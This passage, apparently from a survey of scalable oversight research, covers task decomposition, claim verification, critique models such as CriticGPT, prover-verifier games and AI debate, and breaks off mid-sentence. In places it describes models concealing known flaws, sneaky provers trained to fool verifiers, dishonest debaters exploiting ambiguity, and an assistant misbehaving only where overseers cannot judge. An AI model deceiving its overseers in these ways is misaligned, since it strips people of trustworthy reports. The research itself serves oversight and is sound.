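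Factored decomposition was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought, probably because some subquestions are harder to answer out of context. When a model follows its stated reasoning, that reasoning may still be bad, but an overseer who finds a bad step has better evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Finding the step that fails

Ought's early trials, including the film-review and relay experiments, used people for every step. By 2021, language models could do some of the work. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise books by first summarising short sections, then summarising the summaries until one remained. A person could judge a single step by reading a few pages instead of the whole book. According to Reppert and colleagues, this decomposition improved the summaries and made human feedback possible. Book summarisation divides naturally into a tree of subtasks,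 but the summaries may drop an early detail that seems minor and becomes important only later in the book.

Reppert and colleagues at Ought studied how a developer can find and repair a bad decomposition. The developer starts with a simple split and runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer traces the calls to find the one that failed, then improves it or splits it further. They used this method on three question-answering tasks about scientific papers. For each task, they started with a two-step system that picked the most relevant paragraph and asked a language model to answer from it.

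| Task | Held-out examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a clinical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to a treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The first step in the placebo task was to decide whether a trial had used a placebo. The original system was right 71% of the time, and its mistakes came from picking a paragraph that didn't answer the question. The new version had two branches. One copied the developers' reasoning by listing the groups in the trial and checking whether any had received a placebo. The other tried to answer the question from each paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98%, and the trace of calls showed that almost all the improvement came from the second branch. A program that searched for words like "placebo" reached 94%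 on this step, but it could describe the placebo only 10% of the time.

Adding steps sometimes lowered accuracy. On the treatment-adherence task, better paragraph selection raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and giving the model worked examples from experts raised it to 70%. Adding a step that reviewed the selected paragraphs together instead lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%, and a step that filled in missing context for each paragraph had the same effect. The worked examples produced about half of the gain on this task and a little under half on the language-processing papers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of decomposition.

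The developers had the correct answers whenever they looked for a fault, but an overseer in real use would not have them. The study is therefore better evidence that visible steps make a system easier to repair than that they let someone supervise work they can't judge. Combining steps is also a separate skill. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which models that answered every subquestion correctly still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time.

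Splitting tasks helped in Reppert and colleagues' study because the models of the time used long documents poorly. They worried about competition from end-to-end training, where developers reward the final result and leave the model to work out its own method. Without better tools for building decomposed systems, they expected end-to-end training to eventually perform far better. Amplification would avoid running the subtasks for every answer by training a model to give the combined answer directly, but it would also remove the visible steps, so developers who want to inspect those steps have to keep running the subtasks.

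### Checking one claim at a time

Fact-checking is a good test of whether decomposition is worth the extra computation. A system splits a text into claims, checks each against a source, and combines the results. With current methods, this often does no better than asking for a single verdict. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) compared several approaches using the same 7-billion-parameter model. When asked directly whether a document supported a claim, the model scored 83.7% on nine datasets, where the score is the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on refuted claims. Eight existing decomposition methods scored between 75.2% and 81.9%.

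Roy Dipta and colleagues then trained the model to ask better questions. A rewarded question had to be answerable from the document, address a single point and affect the verdict. To test the last condition, they removed the answer to one question and had a larger model judge the claim again from the rest. The reward for question $i$ was

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict was right and became wrong} \\ 0.5 & \text{if it was right and stayed right} \\ 0 & \text{if it was wrong and stayed wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if it was wrong and became right} \end{cases}$$

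The lowest $R_i$ applied to the whole set, so several good questions could not make up for a harmful one. Training raised the small model's score to 86.3%, nearly matching the best baselines using a 32-billion-parameter model (86.5%) and GPT-4.1-mini (86.8%). On two datasets from outside the training domains, the small model scored 69.8%, while the larger models scored 71.8% and 73.8%. The larger models also split the claims, so these results test how well a small model can be trained to split them and do not directly compare splitting a claim with judging it whole.

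The system remained nearly as accurate when only 10% of the training claims had correct labels. For the rest, Roy Dipta and colleagues replaced the missing label with the majority verdict among the model's own attempts. This has the same weakness as amplification, described above, because the model is rewarded for a mistake that most of its attempts share.

How finely a text is split into claims also affects how accurately it is verified. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) compared methods on six sets of model-written text, using a score that weights supported and unsupported texts equally. One method produced about 23 claims per text on average and scored 65.5%. Another produced fewer than two and scored 65.9%. The paper's own trained 8-billion-parameter model produced about eight and scored 71.8%, slightly above a 405-billion-parameter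 model that was only prompted. Very fine splitting yields claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", which add work and sometimes errors, while very coarse splitting can hide a false claim among true ones. On one set of long answers, the method with fewer than two claims recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

The training reward can push a model towards coarse splitting. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded only correct formatting and agreement between the checker's verdict and the known label, their model produced fewer claims. Its score on questions from an unfamiliar dataset fell from 68.6% before training to 64.9% or 58.9%, depending on how they calculated the reward. Adding a separate reward for claim quality, and first training the model on examples from a larger one, removed most of the drop.

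Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, directly compared a cheap checker working on split claims with a large model judging the whole. The task was to find factual errors in reviews of scientific papers. One reviewer, for instance, complained that researchers had tested their method only on a model that wasn't publicly available, though the paper also reported results with a public one. GPT-5.5 rewrote each comment as up to six explicit premises without reading the paper. Jev, a cheap decision model that returns a probability instead of writing text, then checked each premise $q_i$ against the paper. If $p_i$ is the probability that premise $q_i$ is true, the comment's score is

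$$s = \min_i p_i$$

because a single false premise makes the comment factually wrong. The table gives the chance that a random comment with an error scores lower than a random correct one, so guessing would get 50%.

| Field of the reviews | GPT-5.5 judging the whole comment | Jev judging the whole comment | Jev checking the premises | Cost of the split system relative to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
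| Language processing | 63.2% | 49.9% | 63.0% | 51% |
| Machine learning | 66.9% | 61.2% | 68.7% | 47% |
| Natural sciences | 67.8% | 58.7% | 67.5% | 47% |

A checker did no better than guessing on one field, but splitting the comments into parts made it about as good as a much more expensive model. The saving came from not having GPT-5.5 read the long paper. When GPT-5.5 also checked the premises, it was no more accurate than Jev, and the process cost 3.1 times as much as judging the comments without splitting them.

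Both systems in the comparison were weak, so matching GPT-5.5 was not a high standard. Only about one in twenty language-processing comments contained an error, so most of the flagged comments would be correct. The split system fell behind GPT-5.5 when the labels also counted errors of judgement, such as treating a trivial concern as important. A comment can be unreasonable even when all its premises are true, and the lowest premise score will not reveal this. The split also introduced new errors. In a sample of false alarms from the language-processing reviews, 58% arose because GPT-5.5 had changed or added to what the reviewer said.

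The split system lost its cost advantage when the systems could check all the comments on a paper together. GPT-5.5 then read the paper only once, and without extended reasoning it scored 67.8% at 8% of the original cost. The split system scored 69.0% at 20% of the original cost, and the difference in scores was not significant. Someone who wants only a score would do better to use GPT-5.5 on the whole review. But the split system also shows a human which premise looks false, so the human can check one statement instead of rereading the paper.

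### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions can't be split into parts that people can answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose dividing responsibility among experts instead. Suppose a patient has one of several diseases, each from a different branch of medicine, and no doctor can tell which. A heart specialist may still be able to rule out heart disease. Each specialist looks at the whole case but judges only the diagnosis in their own field.

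For each question, the overseer picks one of the $K$ possible answers at random and asks the relevant expert whether it is correct. If the expert says yes, the overseer knows the correct answer. More often the expert says no, which rules out one option. The overseer can't tell from these rejections whether a model answered a particular question correctly, but can use them across many questions to estimate the model's accuracy.

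Let $A$ be that accuracy. When the model is right, it always avoids the option that the expert ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of $K-1$ wrong options, and the expert was equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The model therefore avoids the rejected option with probability

$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

which rearranges to

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

If there are four options and the model avoids the rejected one 92% of the time, its estimated accuracy is $3 \times 0.92 - 2 = 76\%$. The estimate is correct on average, but it needs more data. To be as precise as an estimate from known answers, it takes

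$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

times as many questions. That is about 3.6 times in this example. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times.

Yin and colleagues tested the method by generating the experts' replies from datasets with known answers. For summaries of medical papers, the estimate from rejections alone was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. For a small set of Japanese financial reports in 16 industries, the estimate from rejections was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels, and it varied widely from sample to sample. Combining rejections with the few correct answers that experts supplied gave an estimate of 18.0%. Yin and colleagues also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising several model calls, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

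The experts' replies were simulated and contained no mistakes, but real experts would make some. The formula multiplies any error in $q$ by $K-1$, so with 16 options, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated accuracy by 15 points. Yin and colleagues suggest extensions for biased or uncertain experts and for overlapping fields.

They also suggest applying the idea to software by asking the engineer responsible for each component to confirm that a bug doesn't come from it. This works if exactly one component is at fault. In the hospital's system, two files could handle time zones inconsistently even though each works as documented. Both engineers could then correctly say that their own file isn't at fault, and together they would rule out every possible source of the bug.

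## Critiques that point the overseer to a flaw

A critique is a statement, usually written by a model, that points to a specific flaw in an answer. For the hospital's two engineers, a useful critique would be that one file stores times in universal time and the other reads them as local time. The judge can then confirm or reject that single claim instead of searching the whole change.

### From searching to confirming

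*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from programming. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are in the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". A critic objected that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer who had overlooked this flaw can confirm it in a minute by asking for a file in "/safedir-old", which the function will wrongly open.

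For a critique to help in this way, the answer must contain a flaw, and the critic must find it, report it and describe it so that the judge can check it. Some flaws get lost at each step. If the critic finds 80% of flaws and reports 90% of those, and the judge confirms 90% of the correct reports, the share that comes to light is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 65\%$$

If the critic reports only 10% of the flaws it finds, perhaps because training has led it to protect its own work, the share falls to about 7%.

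The judge can't always check a correct report of a flaw. A complex bug may involve so many lines of a program that nobody can explain it briefly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a proposal to solve climate change. Evaluating it may raise hard economic questions whose answers may depend on climate forecasts. A critique of such a proposal could be as hard to judge as the proposal itself.

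### Knowing about a flaw without reporting it

Saunders and colleagues distinguish three abilities. Generating is writing an answer, discriminating is telling whether an answer has a flaw, and critiquing is saying what the flaw is. To compare them, they measured how much each of the last two improves a model's choice between its own answers:

- $G$ is the average quality of a single answer.
- $D$ is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
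- $C$ is the average quality when the model also writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious fault wins.

The difference $D - G$ shows how well the model can recognise its own bad answers, while $D - C$ compares what it can recognise with what it can explain to a person. Suppose single answers are right half the time, so a perfect choice between two would be right 75% of the time. If the model's own choices are right 68% of the time and those of a person using its critiques are right 60% of the time, then $D - C$ is 8 percentage points. The model has rejected some bad answers without giving the person a good reason to reject them. Since one model performed all the tasks, it may detect flaws that it doesn't report.

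On summaries of short texts, $D - C$ was positive and stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability, so the models' ability to critique showed no sign of catching up with their ability to discriminate. The gap was also positive on a logic puzzle, but negative on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension tests. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault.

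A positive gap can have causes other than unreported knowledge. The model might detect a careless author's writing style and predict that the summary has a flaw without identifying it. Some judgements are also hard to put into words, much as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to say how. The measure can also miss deliberate concealment, because a model that kept a flaw out of both its verdict and its critique would show no gap.

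A critic can also reveal flaws that a discriminator would miss. If no reviewer knows about some type of security hole, a discriminator trained on the reviewers' labels will learn that code containing it is fine. A critic that has learned to make claims people can verify might still point out the hole.

### Early results on summaries

The same study tested whether critiques help people find flaws in answers. Each answer summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One answer said that a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. The critic was a model trained to imitate critiques written by people. Evaluators looked for flaws either without help or with eight of the model's critiques.

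Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. That person then checked what the evaluators found.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of evaluators' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With critiques to help them, evaluators found more flaws without becoming noticeably less accurate. On summaries that the model had written, they reported a flaw 78% of the time with help and 54% without it. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws they found were minor, and the task was easy, taking people at most about ten minutes. The critic was also unlikely to raise anything that the people who trained it would not have written themselves.

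### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code. Their method was RLHF with an extra step at the start:

1. Contractors insert a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describe it as if they had caught it in a review. They are asked to confirm that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
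2. The contractors compare four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description. They rate whether each critique catches the inserted bug, whether it misses any other serious problem, and whether it invents problems or complains about trivial ones.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score highly.

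Raters know from the inserted bug what a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often about which critiques were good.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked to review the code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, the figure was 63%. These bugs are a less artificial test, but they tend to be easier because a person had already caught each one.

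McAleese and colleagues also gave human reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. The reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone. The assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer than it did, though still more than unassisted people. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

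The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of this data did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of supposedly flawless answers by this much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, but they do show that the critic was good at choosing which answers to recheck.

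The code samples were short, and none required the critic to read several files, so the hospital's 60,000-line change would be a much harder test. The study also did not train a new generator on the assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they warn that critics could introduce consistent errors into the ratings.

### The cost of false alarms

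In the flawless-data experiment, about three-quarters of CriticGPT's reports were wrong or not serious enough to change the rating much. Every such report takes time to check. Suppose the hospital's engineer has 16 working hours and needs 20 minutes per report, so they can check 48 reports. One critic produces 200 reports, of which five describe real bugs. If the engineer picks reports at random, they will find 1.2 of the real bugs on average, with a 25% chance of finding none. Another critic produces 40 reports, of which three describe real bugs. It misses more bugs, but the engineer can check every report and find all three.

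McAleese and colleagues observed the same trade-off. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. To control this, they sampled 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \lambda\, n(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of passages it objects to, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favour longer critiques. They do not know which setting would be best for training a generator, because finding out would mean repeating the whole training process for each one.

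False alarms do further damage when the judge believes them. In training, the generator loses reward for correct work and may learn to avoid anything that tends to attract objections. In a check before release, the engineer rejects a sound change. Saunders and colleagues point out that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Rewarding a critic for convincing the judge would encourage misleading critiques.

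### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can correctly call an answer wrong and still misidentify the flaw. If a model misreads a blood test and recommends the wrong treatment, a critic might object only to the dose. A judge who agrees will rightly reject the answer but won't learn that the model misread the blood test. An evaluation that scores only verdicts would still count the critique as fully correct.

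Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets to measure the difference. They contain long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science and programming, plus a mixed set on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or recorded what was wrong with it. The datasets test whether a critic gives the right verdict and whether the error it names in a flawed solution matches the one the expert recorded. A critic that called everything flawed would be right about every flawed solution but wrong about every correct one, and comparing the errors it named with the experts' would show whether it had found anything real.

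Part of the programming set tests critiques of critiques. It consists of arguments with a correct verdict on whether a program works but incorrect reasoning. The critic has to explain the flaw in the reasoning. Such cases matter for oversight because a judge who relies on the verdict alone cannot notice when the reasoning no longer supports it.

The datasets have weaknesses as tests. A language model decides whether the critic's explanation matches the expert's, so its errors affect the score. Many of the flaws are not mistakes that a model made naturally. The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) suggests adding flaws from systems trained to evade detection. It also reports that frontier models of the time already matched or beat conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. The datasets are therefore more useful for studying weaker judges than for measuring the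 best current critics.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Instead of adding a critique, developers can train the generator to write answers whose flaws are easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility. In their method, a larger model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. Training alternates between two steps:

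1. The verifier learns to predict correctness from solutions by provers from earlier rounds, using the known answers to the problems.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

Let $v$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. A simple reward that meets the paper's conditions is $1 + v$ when the prover does what its role requires and 0 when it does not. A helpful prover gets 1.9 for a correct solution that scores 0.9 and 1.4 for one that scores 0.4, but nothing for a wrong solution, however convincing. It therefore learns to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. A prover in the sneaky role gives the verifier increasingly subtle mistakes, so the verifier can't rely on superficial signs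 of quality.

The goal is a version of completeness and soundness. If $\pi$ is the helpful prover and $x$ is a problem, the prover's solution should be correct and the verifier should accept it:

$$\text{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

For every other prover $\pi'$ of the same type, the verifier should reject any incorrect solution:

$$\text{correct}(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

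Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover can be any deterministic function, meeting both conditions is equivalent to finding an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds. Language models do not fit this assumption, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The experiments therefore test soundness only against a limited set of attacks.

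The prover rewarded only for correct answers was the most accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. The helpful prover's solutions were more legible but less often correct, though it was still more accurate than the model before training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Later rounds of training recovered some of the lost accuracy.

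Although people took no part in the training, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as it went on, and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Small verifiers and hurried people evidently share some weaknesses, so a developer could use a small verifier to train a model to write solutions that people can check more easily. But the same process also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. The training also requires correct answers throughout, so for tasks where nobody knows them, developers would have to hope that habits learned on mathematics carry over.

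### Critiques of critiques

A critique may itself be too hard for the judge to check. Leike discusses a bug that someone can demonstrate only with a complicated test. The engineer then needs another assistant to look for mistakes in the test. More generally, if the judge can recognise a valid objection, written $V$, an answer $a$ is good when no critique $c$ of it is valid:

$$\forall c\;\; \neg V(a, c)$$

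If the judge can't evaluate those critiques directly, a second model can try to refute each one. The answer now stands if every critique $c$ has a valid refutation $d$:

$$\forall c\;\exists d\;\; V(c, d)$$

The judge only needs to understand the refutation, but the models have to find the strongest objection at each level. Leike also worries that an assistant may know better than the overseer which tasks the overseer can't yet judge, and may misbehave only on those.

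Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at each level of critique. A first-level critic read two answers to a multiple-choice question and gave their own answer with reasons. A second-level critic read the same material plus two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also read two second-level critiques. Critics did not have to name a flaw at any level. The 32 participants, all graduates, first judged each other's work, then the work of two Qwen2.5 models on questions where the models generally outperformed them. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were right.

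| Whose work people judged | Answering alone | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| People, mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| 7B model, mathematics | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| 72B model, mathematics | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| 7B model, English | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| 72B model, English | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

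Accuracy rose at every level tested when people judged other people, including on three other tasks that stopped at the second level. When people judged models, accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it fell at the second level and then recovered. The human tasks had 64 questions each, and if the model tasks did too, as the percentages suggest, each fall is a difference of one to three questions. The data are too sparse to establish where the benefit ends, but they don't support the claim that judging keeps getting easier with depth.

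Some of the gain also comes from pooling more people's work. A second-level critique draws on four earlier contributions, so Wen, Lou and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, the second level scored 90.6%, while a vote among people answering alone scored 81.8%. But in English, a vote among first-level critics scored 60.8%, almost exactly the same as the second level, and the two tied on Chinese reading comprehension.

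Wen and colleagues also had models critique their own answers in the same way, but in most settings, critiques at any level barely improved on the first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B read one right and one wrong answer, it ended up with the right one 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and further levels of critique hardly changed either figure. These models are small and old, but the result shows how a chain of critiques can fail. If each level mostly repeats what it reads, an error that both first answers share will reach the judge looking as if several levels of critique had confirmed it.

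## Debate as a check on one branch of a decomposition

A chain of critiques can fail because each critic has little reason to contradict the one before. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game that gives two models opposite interests:

1. Both models receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
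3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
4. That model wins and the other loses.

The two debating models may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to lie. Developers would train a model by having it debate itself, as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. After training, they could skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

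Suppose two models debate where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Neither model lists everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures. A model that switches its answer to Hawaii halfway through loses.

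Debate uses both decomposition and the gap between evaluating and generating. The debaters decompose the question by choosing what to dispute, and the judge evaluates only the final subquestion on which they still disagree. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with factored cognition, which requires somebody to work through the whole tree of subquestions, while a debate follows one branch.

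### A million leaves in 20 rounds

Suppose the hospital has 1,048,576 free-text notes ($2^{20}$) and wants to know how many record a drug allergy. A person reading one note a minute without a break would need two years. One model, the defender, answers 61,204. The true number is 61,950, and a second model, the challenger, says the defender is wrong.

The defender must now give a count for each half of the notes. It says 30,700 for the first half and 30,504 for the second, and the judge checks that these add up to 61,204. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and the challenger has to say which. It picks the second half, which really contains 31,250 such notes. The defender splits that half in the same way, and the debate continues:

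$$2^{20} \to 2^{19} \to 2^{18} \to \dots \to 2 \to 1$$

After 20 rounds, the models disagree about a single note. The defender says that note 734,211 records no allergy. The judge reads it, finds an allergy to penicillin, and declares the challenger the winner. If the defender had been honest, both counts would have been right in every round, and any note the challenger chose would have confirmed the defender's claim. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

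The judge has to check 20 additions and read one note, but the verdict depends entirely on that reading. If the judge misreads one note in 1,000, an honest defender would lose on any of about 1,050 notes. A dishonest challenger that could predict the judge's mistakes could steer the debate to one of them every time. Since only one note is in dispute, the hospital could have several people read it, though this won't help if they all misread it the same way.

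### What the opponent adds

Debate makes the defender commit to smaller and smaller claims until the judge can check one. Critique alone would not settle the hospital's question. A critic might correctly report that the total is 746 too low, but the judge could confirm this only by counting. If the critic named a note the defender overlooked, the judge couldn't confirm that either, because the judge doesn't know which notes the defender counted.

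Debate also changes the second model's incentive. A critic may gain nothing from revealing a subtle flaw, but a debater is rewarded for winning, so it benefits from reporting a flaw that would decide the debate. It can also benefit from misleading objections if they persuade the judge, but its opponent can reply and gains by exposing them.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to see how much an opponent helps the judge beyond hearing a capable model's explanation. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes an early version of this comparison. They planned to compare debate with how well judges did after reading a single explanation of either a correct or an incorrect answer.

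### How much a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to study what a judge could learn from a perfect debate. They modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time procedure $H$ and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

A judge working alone computes $H(q)$ for a question $q$ and can solve problems in P. With one advocate, the judge can also solve problems in NP by checking a proposed solution $x$, such as a route through a network. With two debaters, the second can respond to the first. A holiday destination $x$ is the best choice if the judge still prefers it to every rival $y$ that the second debater can suggest. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every" to the formula.

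| What the judge hears | The answer is yes if | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $H(q)$ | P |
| One advocate | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| A claim and a reply | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\text{P}$, one level above NP |
| A debate of polynomial length | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \dots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such a computation may run for $2^n$ steps, but $n$ rounds of halving reduce the dispute to one step. In each round, the defender states what the memory contains at the midpoint, and the challenger says which half contains an error. The judge checks only the one step that remains. PSPACE contains P and NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger than either, though nobody has proved that it is larger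 than even P.

PSPACE also describes recursion to polynomial depth, which is closer to how amplification works, so Irving and colleagues expect the two methods to have similar power in theory. But basic amplification needs a person to think of good subquestions, while in debate the models choose which branch to examine. A shallow debate can also do more than a shallow tree. Finding the best of 1,000 destinations takes one proposal and one counterproposal, whereas a tree that compares destinations in pairs needs ten levels.

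### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes optimal play, so a debater with a winning move must find it, even if that means knowing the exact state of an exponentially long computation halfway through. Irving and colleagues therefore offer the result as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues' central claim about real debates is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary with the setting. The claim could fail if a lie takes one plausible sentence but refuting it requires a concept the judge doesn't know, or if judges cling to what they already believe. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence. If these combine by a simple rule such as addition, the debaters can narrow the dispute to one piece, but Irving and colleagues are not sure this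 works in general.

Training may also fail to produce good debaters. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a version that has started lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) addresses the two risks through separate claims that developers would have to support: that the system has become good at debate, and that a system good at debate is mostly honest.

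### Debating about handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They couldn't lie about a pixel's value. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. The researchers had already trained it to recognise digits from random pixels containing ink.

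In the main version, the liar had to name its digit before the first move, and the judge chose whichever of the two named digits seemed more likely. For each image, the researchers played the game with each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if the judge chose the wrong digit in any of those games. In the other version, the liar didn't have to name a digit, and won if the judge gave any wrong answer.

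| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Even though a liar chose half the pixels, the judge did better than with randomly chosen pixels. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit, which added over 25 percentage points with four pixels. The order of play mattered less. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

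The experiment gives a rough idea of what near-optimal play can achieve, but it doesn't show that training would produce such play. The players chose each pixel with a search that tried 10,000 continuations using the judge's own network, not with trained models of their own. The liar could still exploit weaknesses in the judge. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy, probably because the honest player could only reveal pixels with ink and so couldn't point to the gap where an 8 would have a line.

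### Questioning a copy of the debater

Dishonest debaters are harder to catch when they argue in ordinary language. Barnes and colleagues held debates between people on tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates were unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

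The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim, but dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording. In the hospital example, the defender might count notes that say "no known allergies" in one half but not in the other. The defender could then choose the definition that made whichever count the challenger attacked correct.

Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The challenger questions a copy of the defender from when it made the claim, before it knew which part the challenger would attack. The copy has to say whether "no known allergies" counts as recording an allergy. If different copies disagree, the challenger can show the judge the contradiction. If they all agree on a definition, at least one of the defender's counts is false under it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this is easy with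 language models, because developers can produce such a copy by removing later messages from the model's context.

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends debate's theoretical reach from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Such solutions can be too long to write out, but the challenger can ask separate copies of the defender about different parts. A dishonest defender can't adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones, because no copy knows what the others said.

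### Limiting the work of the honest side

All these results allow the debaters unlimited computing power. With real models, a dishonest debater might use little computation to produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest side to be able to win with only polynomial work, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. They call a debate doubly efficient if it meets this condition and the judge does much less work than the debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has the same aim but uses a single system with no opponent.

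In their model, human judgement is an oracle: the debaters and the judge can ask it questions but can't see how it arrives at its answers. During training, the debaters would predict what people would say, so only the judge's questions would take up human time. If people's answers don't vary, the procedure for an argument of $T$ steps is short:

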